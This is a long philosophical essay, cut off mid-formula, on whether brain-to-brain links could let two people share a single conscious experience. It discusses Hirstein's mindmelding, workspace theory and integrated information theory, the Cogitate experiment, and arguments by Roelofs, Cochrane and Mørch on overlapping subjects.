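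Before a representation reaches the prefrontal lobes, the brain fills in the blind spot of each eye, sharpens the edges of objects, and keeps the tomato's colour steady as the light changes. If surgeons rerouted Ada's optic nerves to Ben's visual system, he would see through her eyes, but his own brain would do this processing. Hirstein instead wants Ben's executive processes to receive the representation after Ada's brain has processed it.

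Bundles of nerve fibres already connect the two regions within each brain. The main ones are the superior longitudinal fasciculus, the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus and the uncinate fasciculus. They contain millions of fibres and carry signals in both directions. Hirstein asks us to imagine that these fibres can stretch, so that surgeons could draw Ada's temporal lobe away from the rest of her brain without breaking any connection. They would add a branch to each bundle, run the branches to Ben's prefrontal lobes, and attach each fibre to the one in the most closely matching position there.

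The surgeons would also need to connect the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to the cortex across the two brains. Hirstein includes these connections to allow binding, the process that joins separate brain activities into a single conscious state. Binding joins colours to shapes and sounds to moving objects. At the highest level, he thinks, it joins representations to the executive processes that act on them, which in this case would belong to different people. Most theories of binding rely on synchrony, in which distant brain areas oscillate together, typically about 40 times a second. The two brains might also need time to adjust to each other.

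In Hirstein's illustration, the surgeons also cut the bundles between Ben's sensory cortex and his prefrontal lobes, so whatever Ben perceives must come from Ada. Ben would then stop noticing the ache in his knee, which his parietal lobe represents, and might notice how Ada's knees feel instead. The paper's abstract describes a different operation, which cuts the bundles in the source's brain and reroutes them to the receiver. That might transfer Ada's experience to Ben, but she would lose touch with it, so only the branched version could let both of them have it.

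### Why a copy would not do

Hirstein insists that Ben would be in contact with Ada's own representation. If Ben had a copy, even a perfect one, he would know her experience only indirectly. Ada's word would then count for more in any disagreement about what they were experiencing, because she would have the original.

Hirstein applies this to a real case in *Mindmelding* (2012), a post on Oxford University Press's blog. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins conjoined at the head, with a bundle of fibres connecting their thalami. Scientists who have examined them believe that signals from one girl's eyes split and reach the visual areas of both brains. Hirstein thinks this early split produces two similar experiences, one in each girl. If the split came later, he argues, the twins could react differently to a single percept.

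The distinction is easy to overlook. Kaj Sotala, who has written with Harri Valpola about joining minds completely, admits in his *Book review* (2013) that he found this part of Hirstein's book uninteresting. He summarizes the proposal as A's experience being "relayed to the brain of B", who then experiences essentially the same thing, which could easily describe a copy. A good copy would be enough for communication or entertainment, but it wouldn't refute the claim that experience is private.

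Hirstein's book *Mindmelding* (2012) also contains a theory of colour that suits the design. He holds that colours exist only as brain states, and that their function is to help executive processes work with perception, as when someone picks the red apples and leaves the green ones. If Ada's colours are states of her sensory cortex, Ben would get her colours by connecting to it. He might discover that what she calls red is what he would call green, as in Locke's puzzle. (Dennett's question about the plug applies here too.)

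Closer To Truth's *Hirstein's Mindmelding* gives a version of what Ben might say: "Wow, I am experiencing your conscious visual states." On Hirstein's account, "I" refers to Ben's executive network and "your conscious visual states" to activity in Ada's brain. This would explain how the sentence could be true, but Ben's saying it would not show that it is true.

Hirstein holds that Ben could have part of Ada's conscious state but not all of it. The whole state includes her executive processes as well as her representations. If Ben had both, Hirstein argues, he would have become Ada, and Ada would just be experiencing her own consciousness again. He thinks people miss this because "what it's like to be x" can mean having some of x's consciousness or having all of it. Defenders of privacy say that nobody else can have any of it, so one shared colour experience would prove them wrong.

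### Is there an experience for Ben to reach?

All this assumes that the activity in Ada's sensory cortex is already conscious when Ben's executive processes reach it. Suppose Ada is looking towards the tomato but is so absorbed in a phone call that she doesn't notice it. Her sensory cortex represents something red while her executive processes are occupied with the call.

Hirstein would say that the representation can be conscious anyway. He distinguishes between a state being conscious and someone being conscious of it, as when we don't notice the feeling of the shoes on our feet until we attend to it. Ben could then become conscious of a red that Ada has not noticed. Levy reports that, according to the book, this could happen even if Ada never becomes conscious of the red.

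Global workspace theory implies otherwise. On this theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as those for speech and planning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) states that entering this workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less". Ada's unnoticed red never enters her workspace, so on this theory she does not experience it. If Ben's prefrontal cortex picks up the signal and his brain broadcasts it, Ben experiences red. Ada's eyes and sensory cortex have acted as a sense organ for him. The outcome is rendering, even though Ben's own visual cortex was not involved.

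It is harder to say what happens if Ada does notice the tomato. Dehaene and Naccache describe entry into the workspace as an "ignition", a sudden surge of self-amplifying activity that begins about a quarter of a second after the stimulus. It spreads through the prefrontal cortex and other regions and strengthens activity in the sensory circuits that supplied the information. So Ada's sensory cortex might take part in both her ignition and Ben's. These could be two processes that share a part. But if activity in each person's prefrontal lobes also helped sustain activity in the other's by way of Ada's sensory cortex, there might be a single process spread over two brains. Workspace theorists developed their theory for single brains, and it doesn't settle which description is right.

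Levy puts the burden of proof on Hirstein, who identifies conscious states with bound representations. Some evidence suggests that binding can happen unconsciously. For example, people become aware of incongruous images sooner than ordinary ones, so the brain apparently registers how an image's parts relate before the person is aware of them. Hirstein could reply that these states were conscious before the person could report them. Levy accepts that this fits the evidence. But the evidence fits equally well with the view that the states became conscious only when executive processes accessed them, and this view keeps the usual link between being conscious of something and being able to report it.

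A theory is not true just because it preserves a convenient link, so suppose Hirstein is right that Ada's red is conscious without any executive processes. He takes introspection to be a causal interaction between executive processes and a representation, which gives him a good argument from parity. If Ada's nerve fibres make her aware of the red, similar fibres carrying the same impulses to similar tissue in Ben's brain should make him aware of it too.

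The argument works only if the fibres give Ada her experience. Perhaps the red is already hers because it belongs to the same total experience as the hum of her fridge, and her executive processes merely pick it out. Ben's fibres might then let him pick out the red without experiencing it. He could name the colour, point to the tomato and remember it later, and still not see anything.

Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a maximum of integrated cause and effect within a physical system, makes this possibility more definite. IIT's proponents expect to find that maximum mainly in the posterior cortex, and they predict that people would still experience faces if their prefrontal cortex were inactive. They can therefore agree with Hirstein that Ada's experience of red needs no executive processes. But under IIT, if Ben's prefrontal lobes received signals from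 the maximum in Ada's brain but remained outside it, he would not share her experience, however accurately he described the tomato.

Hirstein's view has a further difficulty. According to Levy, Hirstein accepts that synchronised oscillations in a petri dish would be a conscious state without a subject. But if an experience has to feel some way to somebody, the dish would contain no experience. Ada's cortex might not have contained one either while she was on the phone, because Hirstein identifies the self with executive processes, and hers were not involved. The experience would then begin when somebody's executive processes took up the representation, which brings Hirstein closer to workspace theory than he seems to want.

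### What recordings from the front and back of the brain show

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the Cogitate Consortium that bears on Hirstein's anatomical account. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of workspace theory and IIT agreed beforehand on the experiment and on which results would count against each theory, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

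The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity with brain scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. They then tested whether software could use the recordings to identify what a person was seeing.

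With electrodes towards the back of the brain, the software distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy. With prefrontal electrodes, it managed about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The software could also use signals from the rear electrodes to identify which way a face was turned, with about 95% accuracy after the team combined trials, but it could not do this with the prefrontal ones. With magnetic recordings from the prefrontal area, it identified the direction 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from areas further back. The team found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was seeing. Adding the prefrontal signals to the rear ones did not improve the software's accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

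Ada's posterior cortex therefore looks like the right place to connect Ben if he is to experience her tomato in detail. The results fit less well with Hirstein's claim that the prefrontal areas he identifies with the self contain no representations, because prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects whether or not the task required participants to tell them apart.

Dehaene (2026) cites further evidence from recordings of prefrontal neurons during binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and perception alternates between them. The images moved up or down, and the researchers used the subject's eye movements to infer which one it perceived, without asking for a response. Prefrontal neurons switched on and off with the perceived direction. So even with his sensory cortex disconnected, Ben might represent part of what he perceives in his own prefrontal lobes.

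The Cogitate results don't show that posterior activity is conscious by itself, because participants saw clear images in the centre of their vision and their frontal lobes could process those images. The experiment included no case like Ada's failure to notice the tomato. Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when the brain represents or monitors it in some further way, and Ferrante and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Their results challenge theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but not those in which it only makes posterior content conscious. The második kind is the one that poses a problem for Hirstein.

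Both of the theories being tested made some predictions that failed. Workspace theorists had predicted a prefrontal ignition when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed this pattern. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas within the posterior cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted, but the team did not find this. The second result is less conclusive because only 12 of the electrodes inside the skull were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

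In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and note that the consortium declined to give a verdict. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a further test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. For now, the evidence supports Hirstein's view of where the detail in visual experience comes from, but not his view that this detail is conscious before executive processes take it up.

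### Two sets of executive processes

Hirstein expects Ben to find the link strange and possibly frightening. Ada's executive processes would keep changing the representation he was experiencing, and he would feel unable to control it. To avoid a struggle, Hirstein suggests blocking the influence of one person's frontal lobes at first, or letting the two take turns.

Levy sees a more serious problem. Even if the self consists of executive processes, it may affect how an experience feels. Signals run from the prefrontal lobes back to the sensory cortex, and there is evidence that a person's attitudes affect what they consciously perceive. Ben might therefore change Ada's experience of red by gaining access to it. A sense of agency might also affect how an experience feels, even when the person does nothing, and Ada's way of acting on her experience differs from Ben's.

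Feedback from Ben is less of a problem than Levy suggests. If Ben's attention makes the representation in Ada's cortex more vivid, it changes the representation she is using too, so they would still be in contact with the same state. Ben could not find out exactly what Ada's red was like before he was connected, which would make the link less useful for studying her mind, but it could still refute the claim that mental states are private. The sense of agency is a harder problem because it would depend on each person's relation to the representation. The red might feel familiar to Ada and foreign to Ben at the same moment. Hirstein would have to say that the red itself feels the same to both and that the foreignness is a separate experience of Ben's. That is plausible for a patch of colour, but much less so for an emotion or an urge to reach for something.

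Binding creates another difficulty if it works by synchrony. If Ada's representation of the tomato oscillates in step with both her executive processes and Ben's, the two sets of executive processes must also be in step with each other. If synchrony is enough for binding, the link would then bind Ada's executive processes to Ben's as well as to the tomato, and it might produce one subject where Hirstein wants two. He could avoid this by having Ada and Ben take turns, but then they would not have the experience at the same time. He could also say that binding requires more than synchrony. That may well be true, since research on binding was, in his words, "in its infancy".

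### What tuning would change

Because no two brains match fibre for fibre, Ben's prefrontal lobes would at first receive Ada's signals in a pattern they had never learned to use. Hirstein is confident that the brain's plasticity would let it adapt, as it often does after an injury. But this adjustment might turn Ada's signals into a code that Ben's brain learns to interpret, as the decoder rats learned that a long train of pulses meant the right-hand lever, and Ben would then be rendering again.

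Learning to use a signal does not always involve copying what it represents. Ada's prefrontal lobes had to adjust to her sensory cortex as she grew up, yet nobody concludes that she experiences only a copy of her red. If tuning merely taught Ben's executive processes to attend to Ada's representation, name the colour and act on it, his position would resemble hers. If it led his prefrontal lobes to build their own detailed representation of the tomato, he might experience that one instead, and Ada's would only be its cause.

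In the Cogitate results, the prefrontal lobes held little information about orientation or identity, so a detailed prefrontal copy seems unlikely in an ordinary brain. But months of tuning could change what Ben's prefrontal lobes represent. Even if they never formed a copy, his experience could still be new. According to workspace theory, the broadcast in his own brain makes the experience his, and that broadcast would happen however well the two brains were tuned.

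## Whether one experience can belong to two subjects

Suppose Hirstein's surgeons succeed. Ben's executive processes draw on the representation of the tomato in Ada's cortex, no copy forms in Ben's brain, and both of them report red. Even then, Ben shares Ada's experience of red only if a token experience can have two subjects. If it can't, no improvement to the link would let him share it. Several philosophers have defended the possibility, but Hedda Hassel Mørch of the University of Inland Norway argued in a 2025 draft that the idea is contradictory on the most plausible view of what a subject is.

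### Unity that stops halfway

If Ada and Ben share the red, it is part of two total experiences, Ada's, which includes the fridge's hum, and Ben's, which includes the ache in his knee. The hum is unified with the red because Ada has them together, and the red is unified with the ache because Ben has them together. But the hum and the ache are not unified, because nobody has both. So if the red is shared, unity can't be transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Is the same age as" is transitive, unlike "shares a border with". France borders Germany and Germany borders Poland, but France doesn't border Poland.

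If unity is transitive, like being the same age, then the hum and the ache are unified with each other whenever both are unified with the red. Ada and Ben then have a single total experience, so they have merged. They can share the red without merging only if unity can work like bordering, where two countries can each border a third without bordering each other.

Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, accepts this, but adds that unity can still be transitive within each subject. Ada has all of her experiences together. He compares sharing with the "partial unity" account of people whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut. On that account, each hemisphere has some experiences of its own, while others, such as emotions, belong to both.

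Few philosophers accept partial unity, and a common objection is that nobody can imagine what it would be like. Elizabeth Schechter has replied that nobody can imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either, since no single point of view includes both. Her reply works at least as well for Ada and Ben. Anyone can imagine seeing red while a fridge hums, or seeing red with an aching knee. Nobody can imagine a single point of view that includes all three experiences without combining the hum and the ache, but sharing the experience of red doesn't require one.

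### One scratch on the roof and the car

The philosopher Luke Roelofs gives the best-developed defence of sharing. In *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, Roelofs (2016) first distinguishes two facts about Ada's experiences of red and of a hum. They belong to the same subject, and they are unified, so that there is something it is like to have them together. Philosophers had often asked whether one subject's experiences could fail to be unified, but Roelofs asks whether different subjects' experiences could be unified.

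There is a short argument that it could not. Suppose that a link unified Ada's hum with Ben's ache.

1. If two experiences are unified, some larger experience contains both.
2. Every experience has a subject, so the larger one does too, and that subject has both the hum and the ache.
3. No experience has more than one subject.
4. The hum is Ada's, so the subject of the larger experience is Ada. The ache is Ben's, so that subject is also Ben.
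5. Therefore Ada is Ben.

Roelofs accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The third step is usually supported by the rule that Bayne favours, which counts experiences by their subject, their time and how they feel. Roelofs thinks that rules of this kind miscount whenever two things have parts in common. A scratch on a car's roof is also a scratch on the car, but there is only one scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver, both twins metabolise alcohol when the liver does, but the process happens once. If a person's head, torso and four limbs weigh ten kilograms each, the person weighs 60 kilograms, not the 120 we would get by adding the weight of the parts to the weight of the whole.

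So one token experience could belong to two subjects if one subject is part of the other, or if they share a part. Roelofs suggests that we can keep a weaker rule, on which an experience cannot belong to two "discrete" subjects, meaning subjects with no part in common. This rule goes with a weaker form of privacy, on which only subjects closely involved in an experience's occurrence can know it directly. That may preserve much of what people find attractive in privacy, but accepting it means giving up the original claim.

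This helps Ada and Ben less than it first seems to, because two ordinary people are discrete. In a footnote, Roelofs imagines radio transmitters in two brains that unify some of one person's experiences with some of the other's. The two people could remain discrete, but the pair, or some larger group, would have to be a conscious subject as well. Ada would then share her hum with the pair, and Ben his ache, but Ada and Ben would share nothing with each other. Unlike merging, this would leave both of them in existence, but Ben still wouldn't have Ada's experience, so it isn't what most people want from a mind-meld.

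Ben would still have some awareness of the hum, however. Roelofs compares this with looking at a coffee cup. We see only the front, but we see it as the front of something that also has a back. Similarly, Ben would experience his ache as one side of something whose other side he did not have. A more familiar case is seeing anger in somebody's face while knowing that the anger is theirs. Ben's awareness of the hum would be like that, except that it would come through his own experience rather than Ada's expression.

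For Ada and Ben to share the red directly, they would need a part in common, as the twins with one liver have. Hirstein's design might supply one. If Ada's visual cortex serves Ben's executive processes just as it serves hers, it is arguably part of both people. The cortex lies inside Ada's skull and depends on her blood supply, but a shared liver might also lie wholly on one twin's side.

Roelofs (2019) extended the defence in a book, *Combining Minds*, which asks whether several people could constitute a single mind that contains theirs. A critical discussion, *Putting our minds together*, objects that a group does not see red just because one of its members does. The scratch example doesn't answer this objection, because only some properties pass from part to whole. A car has a scratch if its roof does, but a car with round wheels is not round. Roelofs has shown that one instance of a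 property can belong to two things, which is enough to defeat the general rule in step 3. This does not settle whether experiences pass from part to whole as scratches do.

Philosophers disagree about whether unity between subjects could produce a further subject. Miller (2017), in *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism*, argues that if the unity we know from our own experience held between subjects, a new subject would have to exist. Siddharth, in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?*, argues that solutions to the problem of combining subjects often rest on a misunderstanding of it.

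### Where the red is

Cochrane argues from facts about the brain instead. He takes up the question because of the Hogan twins, whose connected thalami let each girl report some of what happens to the other's body. He thinks their reports fit one shared experience and two similar experiences equally well, so he looks for a general principle that would decide between them.

The principle that conscious content is local means that each aspect of what we experience occurs where the brain processes it. Neuroscientists have found no central place where everything comes together to become conscious. So the colour of the tomato occurs where the brain discriminates colour, and if the tomato rolls, its movement occurs where the brain discriminates movement. Brains also process a great deal unconsciously, so some process must make a content conscious. But Cochrane separates that process from the content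 it acts on, so the process might involve the whole brain while the content stays where it is.

Cochrane's main reason for thinking that two people could share an experience is that brains seem not to copy content from one area to another. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse existing machinery. If each later stage needed its own copy of everything before it, the last stages would also resemble a central place where experience comes together, which nobody has found. Damage to a specific site can remove an aspect of experience, and stimulating such a site can produce one. Cochrane concludes that if there is only one site for the red, and two people's brains both draw on it, they share a single conscious experience of red.

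By this standard, existing brain-to-brain links don't let two people share an experience, because the site of the receiver's flash of light is in the receiver's own visual cortex. A cable that activates another brain's colour area also seems to create a second site, though Cochrane allows that two-way connections might make each site available to both people. Hirstein's design should leave only one site. The Cogitate recordings also fit the principle, since they showed no sign of a full copy of the image at the front of the brain.

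A critic can accept all this and still deny that Ada and Ben share an experience, because the red may become conscious only when it interacts with someone's executive processes. There would then be two interactions, one with Ada's processes and one with Ben's, and so two experiences. Cochrane replies that such an interaction carries no content of its own. As far as anyone knows, it consists of brain areas firing in synchrony or stimulating each other, which could not make the experience one of red rather than green. He considers content the essential part of the experience, so if Ada and Ben share the content, they share what matters. He concedes that sharing is impossible if consciousness is entirely a matter of global integration. Dehaene and Naccache's version of workspace theory seems to be a theory of that kind.

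Suppose Ada and Ben each have a process that makes the same content conscious, like two lamps lighting one page. Cochrane counts one experience because there is one content, while his critic counts two because there are two processes. The principle of locality is evidence that there is one content, but it doesn't settle whether to count contents or processes. The critic counts processes because, on Cochrane's own account, a content that no process has made conscious doesn't feel like anything to anybody. Whatever makes the content conscious therefore seems to be at least part of the experience, and Ada and Ben might not share that part.

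### Whether Ben's knee would change Ada's red

Another objection is based on how experiences affect each other. The philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile argued that coffee in Naples will not taste exactly like coffee in Edinburgh, because the surroundings are different. Phenomenal holism is the view that how an experience feels depends on the other experiences that accompany it. Phenomenal essentialism is the view that an experience is nothing apart from how it feels, so a single experience cannot feel two ways. Together, these claims imply that if Ada sees red while hearing a hum and Ben sees red while feeling an ache, their reds will feel slightly different and so are two experiences.

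Basile needs the claim that every part of an experience takes its character from every other part. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), who support IIT, describe an experience as a structured whole and not "a collection of phenomenal atoms". This does not establish Basile's claim, because a whole can have structure without every part taking its character from every other.

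Cochrane argues that parts of an experience have a character of their own, which they can contribute to more than one whole experience. If one person hears a D with an F sharp and another hears the same D with an F natural, the first hears a major third and the second a minor third. The two chords sound quite different, but each listener can still pick out what the D contributes.

Cochrane accepts the drawback that nothing about the shared part can depend on surroundings that only one person experiences, since one experience cannot appear in two conflicting ways. Colour is a difficult case because, in White's illusion, areas of the same colour look lighter or darker depending on the colours around them. Cochrane leaves it unclear how to treat this. Ada and Ben might have to share the tomato's background as well as its red.

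The chord example is persuasive against the idea that a part has no identity outside its whole, but less so as evidence that the part is exactly the same in each whole. Recognising the D in both chords shows that it sounds similar in both, but it may still sound slightly different, which is all Basile's argument needs.

Roelofs has a reply that works even if holism is completely true. Holism is about which experiences are unified, not which have the same subject. In a case of sharing, the red is unified with both the hum and the ache, so its character reflects both and is the same for Ada and Ben. Ada doesn't feel the ache, but her red feels the way a red does when it is unified with an ache. Basile's argument wrongly assumes that an experience Ada does not have cannot affect how her red feels. Mørch says that Goff and Roelofs give the same reply in *In defence of phenomenal sharing*, a chapter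 her draft lists as forthcoming.

The reply blocks the objection, but it has odd consequences. If Ben's knee starts hurting while the cable is on, Ada's experience of red should change slightly, and she might have no idea why. On Cochrane's account, it should stay the same. The red Ben shares would also differ slightly from the one Ada had before the surgeons connected him, as with the feedback that worried Levy.

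### Mørch's contradiction

Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, agrees that holism is too doubtful to exclude sharing. Her own argument depends on what a subject is. She distinguishes two views:

- On the substantive view, which philosophers associate with Descartes, a subject is something distinct from its experiences. It may be like a container that holds them, or like a thing that has them as properties.
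- On the deflationary view, which they associate with Hume, a subject is only a bundle of experiences. Ada just is the hum, the red and whatever else is unified with them.

Mørch prefers the deflationary view, and asks which bundles are subjects. It is not enough for the experiences in a bundle to be unified with each other. If A, B and C are unified with each other but also with D, the subject seems to be the whole of ABCD, and ABC is merely part of it. She therefore defines a subject as a set of experiences that meets two conditions:

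1. The experiences in the set are all unified with each other.
2. None of them is unified with any experience outside the set.

Now suppose there is a subject ABC and also a smaller subject AB. By the first condition, ABC is a subject only if A and B are unified with C, but by the second, AB is a subject only if they are not. These cannot both be true, so if ABC is a subject, AB is not.

Neither Ada nor Ben contains the other, but the same problem arises. Ada would be the set of the hum and the red, and Ben the set of the red and the ache. The red must be unified with the ache for Ben to meet the first condition, but it must not be for Ada to meet the second.

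The core of the argument comes from Miller's *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* (2017), which uses it against cosmopsychism, the view that the whole universe is a conscious subject with minds like ours as parts. Mørch adds the comparison of the two views of subjects and replies to objections. She presents the result as a new defence of IIT's exclusion postulate, which says that conscious systems cannot overlap, though the argument does not depend on IIT. Her draft, last edited in June 2025, is marked as under review. As of December 2026, no published version or reply appears to be available.

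If the hum is unified with the red and the red with the ache, but the hum is not unified with the ache, then no set that includes the red meets both conditions for being a subject. The red alone, the red with the hum, and the red with the ache all fail the second condition, while the hum, the red and the ache together fail the first. The red would then be an experience that nobody has, which is absurd. This problem arises entirely because unity isn't transitive here, so Mørch's definition can give every experience a subject only if it is. Anyone who defends sharing already denies that unity is transitive, and can be expected to reject the definition too. The dispute therefore depends on the reasons for the second condition.

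### Ways out

The substantive view offers one way out. If Ada and Ben are both distinct from the experience of red, it could belong to both of them, much as one house can have two owners. Mørch agrees that this involves no contradiction, but objects that we have no reason to believe in such subjects. Hume pointed out that when we look inward we find experiences and never a further thing that has them. Kant's followers reply that we need a subject to explain why our experiences are unified, but Mørch thinks that a unity relation between the experiences explains this just as well. She adds that giving an experience a second subject would be a further unnecessary assumption.

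This argument is persuasive against Descartes's kind of subject, but a subject could be distinct from its experiences without being mysterious. Bayne attributes experiences to whole organisms, and Hirstein identifies the self with executive processes. We already have reason to believe in organisms and prefrontal lobes, and Ada and Ben are separate organisms with their own prefrontal lobes before anyone connects them. Saying that both have the experience of red therefore doesn't add anything new to the world. Mørch could answer that an organism isn't a subject in her sense, because being an organism doesn't explain why certain experiences go together. That may be so, but then the argument depends on what we want the word "subject" to explain.

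Miller proposes a related solution, in which unity is relative to subjects. The red would be unified with the ache for Ben but not for Ada, just as a shop can be on the left for one pedestrian and on the right for another. Mørch replies that this too presupposes subjects who are distinct from their experiences, since otherwise unity has nothing to be relative to. Miller himself suspects that someone who identifies subjects with experiences could not use this solution.

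A defender of the bundle view might instead suppose that there are two kinds of unity, one joining A, B and C and the other joining only A and B. Each subject would then be bounded with respect to its own kind. Mørch answers that we know of only one kind of unity, the kind that joins our own experiences, and that we imagine the same kind in other people's minds. We cannot form any positive idea of a second. Nor could the second be just like the first. If Ada and Ben shared both the tomato's redness and its roundness, and exactly the same relation joined these two experiences in both subjects, there would be only one relation between the experiences. This seems right, and the only reason anyone has offered to believe in a second kind of unity is to make room for overlap.

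The third option is to drop the second condition. As Mørch reports, Roelofs's 2019 book defends the view that any set of unified experiences is a subject in a minimal sense. Strangely, Ada's visual experiences would then be a subject, and so would her visual experiences minus one tiny spot, or her hunger together with one sound. Roelofs makes this less strange by adding that most such subjects are not persons and have no coherent psychology. Mørch argues against the view from what we can conceive rather than from its strangeness, since objecting to the strangeness might simply assume that minds cannot overlap. She finds it inconceivable that experiences unified with each other and with nothing else should have no subject. But if the experiences are also unified with others, as her own visual experiences are, she can easily conceive of there being no subject that has just those experiences.

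If her intuitions are reliable, they show that meeting both conditions is enough to make a subject, but not that it is necessary. A less extreme way to weaken the definition is to say that a subject is a set of unified experiences where no experience outside the set is unified with *every* experience in it. Ada's visual experiences are not a subject on this definition, because her hum is unified with all of them. For the same reason, AB is not a subject inside ABC. But the hum and the red can be one subject, and the red and the ache another, because the hum and the ache are not unified with each other.

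This intermediate definition keeps the most convincing part of Mørch's case, that ABC is not a separate subject if D is unified with all of it. It drops only the stronger claim that a subject's experiences have no unity at all with anything outside the subject. Mørch answers Roelofs's definition but not this one. She could object that if Ada's red were unified with Ben's ache, Ada ought to notice. That objection is serious, but it does not show a contradiction. Roelofs's comparison with the hidden side of the cup is one attempt to say what Ada would notice.

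### What the views imply for the cable

On Mørch's view, Hirstein's surgery has two possible outcomes. Either Ben has his own experience of red, which resembles Ada's, or the cable unifies her experience of red with his ache, in which case her hum is unified with them too and a single subject has all of their experiences. She takes the same approach to conjoined twins, who could have similar experiences but could not share a token experience. Her view gives a clear answer however the two brains are connected, but it doesn't allow Ada and Ben to have separate minds that overlap slightly, even if their brains do.

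The substantive view allows sharing but needs an account of what makes the experience of red Ben's. If Ben is an organism or a set of executive processes, how the surgeons connected him can explain this. If he is something like a Cartesian soul, it is unclear why a cable would matter. Mørch notes that on the substantive view, someone else could have all of Ada's experience of red without Ada detecting it. Her experience would not rule out that this is already happening.

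If subjects are minimal in Roelofs's sense, sharing an experience is almost trivial. Ada's experience of red already had many subjects before the cable existed, one for each set of unified experiences that included it. The cable would be remarkable only because one of the new subjects was another person, with Ben's memories and plans.

Everyone who allows overlap also faces what philosophers call the problem of the many. The workspace in Ada's brain, minus one neuron, would still count as a workspace if it stood alone. If every workspace is conscious, her head contains an enormous number of overlapping minds. Mørch thinks that most theories of consciousness need an extra rule to prevent this, such as that only the largest workspace is conscious. A defender of sharing could adopt such a rule for the minds inside one head, but would have to explain why it doesn't also apply to Ada and Ben.

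Jonathan Simon has argued that overlapping minds would have absurd moral consequences, because people with more neurons would contain more minds and so matter more. Mørch cites a reply by Roelofs and Jeff Sebo, who suggest that what matters may be the number of token experiences, not the number of subjects who have them. If so, it would matter in practice whether Ben's brain renders Ada's experience or the two of them share it. Ada's toothache would be two pains if Ben's brain rendered it but only one if they shared it, and the shared pain would be no worse than if Ada had it alone. Many people will find that hard to accept, since Ben would be in pain too.

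## When a link would merge two subjects into one

On Mørch's view, a cable that unified even one of Ada's experiences with one of Ben's would unify all of them, leaving one subject instead of two. Philosophers thought about such mergers long before anyone linked two brains, mostly to test ideas about survival. Cochrane mentions the best-known case, from a 1971 paper by Derek Parfit, in which surgeons join half of one person's brain to half of another's.

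Parfit thought that when two people fuse, traits that fit together would both survive, and conflicting ones would weaken or cancel each other. If a Labour voter who hates red hair fuses with a Conservative who loves it, the result is a floating voter who doesn't care about hair colour. Parfit doubted that we have to call this death, and remarked that only very self-satisfied people would think so just because some of their characteristics had changed. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, because what matters in survival comes in degrees.

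All this assumes that the joined halves would make one person. Two unconnected half-brains in the same skull would presumably be two subjects, so whether the halves make one person depends largely on the connections between them.

### How two brains might grow together

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) start from patients who seem to have a separate conscious mind in each hemisphere after surgeons cut their corpus callosum. They reason that if cutting the callosum turns one mind into two, connecting two brains in a similar way should turn two minds into one. They think a merger would need at least millions of fibres, far more than the 96 electrodes in one of the implants they cite.

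The reasoning has a gap, because the two hemispheres of one brain developed together and Ada's and Ben's brains did not. Sotala and Valpola fill it with a mechanism called biased competition. Suppose a patch of Ben's visual cortex receives a signal that could come from a tomato or a red ball. The two interpretations compete, and the one with more support wins. Other areas of his cortex send signals favouring whichever interpretation fits what they already represent. Because every area influences the others in this way, most of the cortex ends up representing the same object at the same time, and on this account that is what it means to attend to the object.

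Fibres from Ada's brain would add more signals to the competition in Ben's. If she attended to the tomato, his cortex would be more likely to select it too, while his aching knee would compete for her attention. Once each brain had enough connections to change the outcome in the other, both would tend to settle on the same thing.

This would take time after the operation, because each area has to learn what the signals from other areas predict. At first, Ben's cortex could not use Ada's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect the learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Their estimate is for an "exocortex", an artificial extension of one person's cortex, but two adult brains would presumably need as long.

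They also think joining could come in degrees, from an occasional exchange of information to full integration. A fully joined economist and physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. But they would probably share a single focus of attention, because separate trains of thought in the same tissue would interfere with each other.

A single focus of attention may still not be enough for a single subject. Two people at a tennis match follow the same ball, and nobody thinks they have merged. The joined brains would be far more tightly coordinated than that, but saying how much coordination is enough requires a theory of what makes a system one subject. Sotala and Valpola do not offer one, and they say they make no claims about why brain processes come with experience at all.

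### Phi and the weakest link

Integrated information theory offers a criterion based on a number, phi. The easiest version to work through is in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004), which begins with a digital camera whose sensor has a million light detectors, each either on or off. The sensor can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, more than enough to register every frame of every film. But if someone cut it into a million separate detectors, the camera would take the same pictures, because no detector affects any other. The parts of a brain do affect each other, and phi measures how strongly they do so across the division where that influence is weakest.

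To calculate phi for a group of elements, divide the group into two parts, A and B. Replace A's outputs with random noise, so that A goes through all its possible states, and see how much B's response depends on them. The result is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

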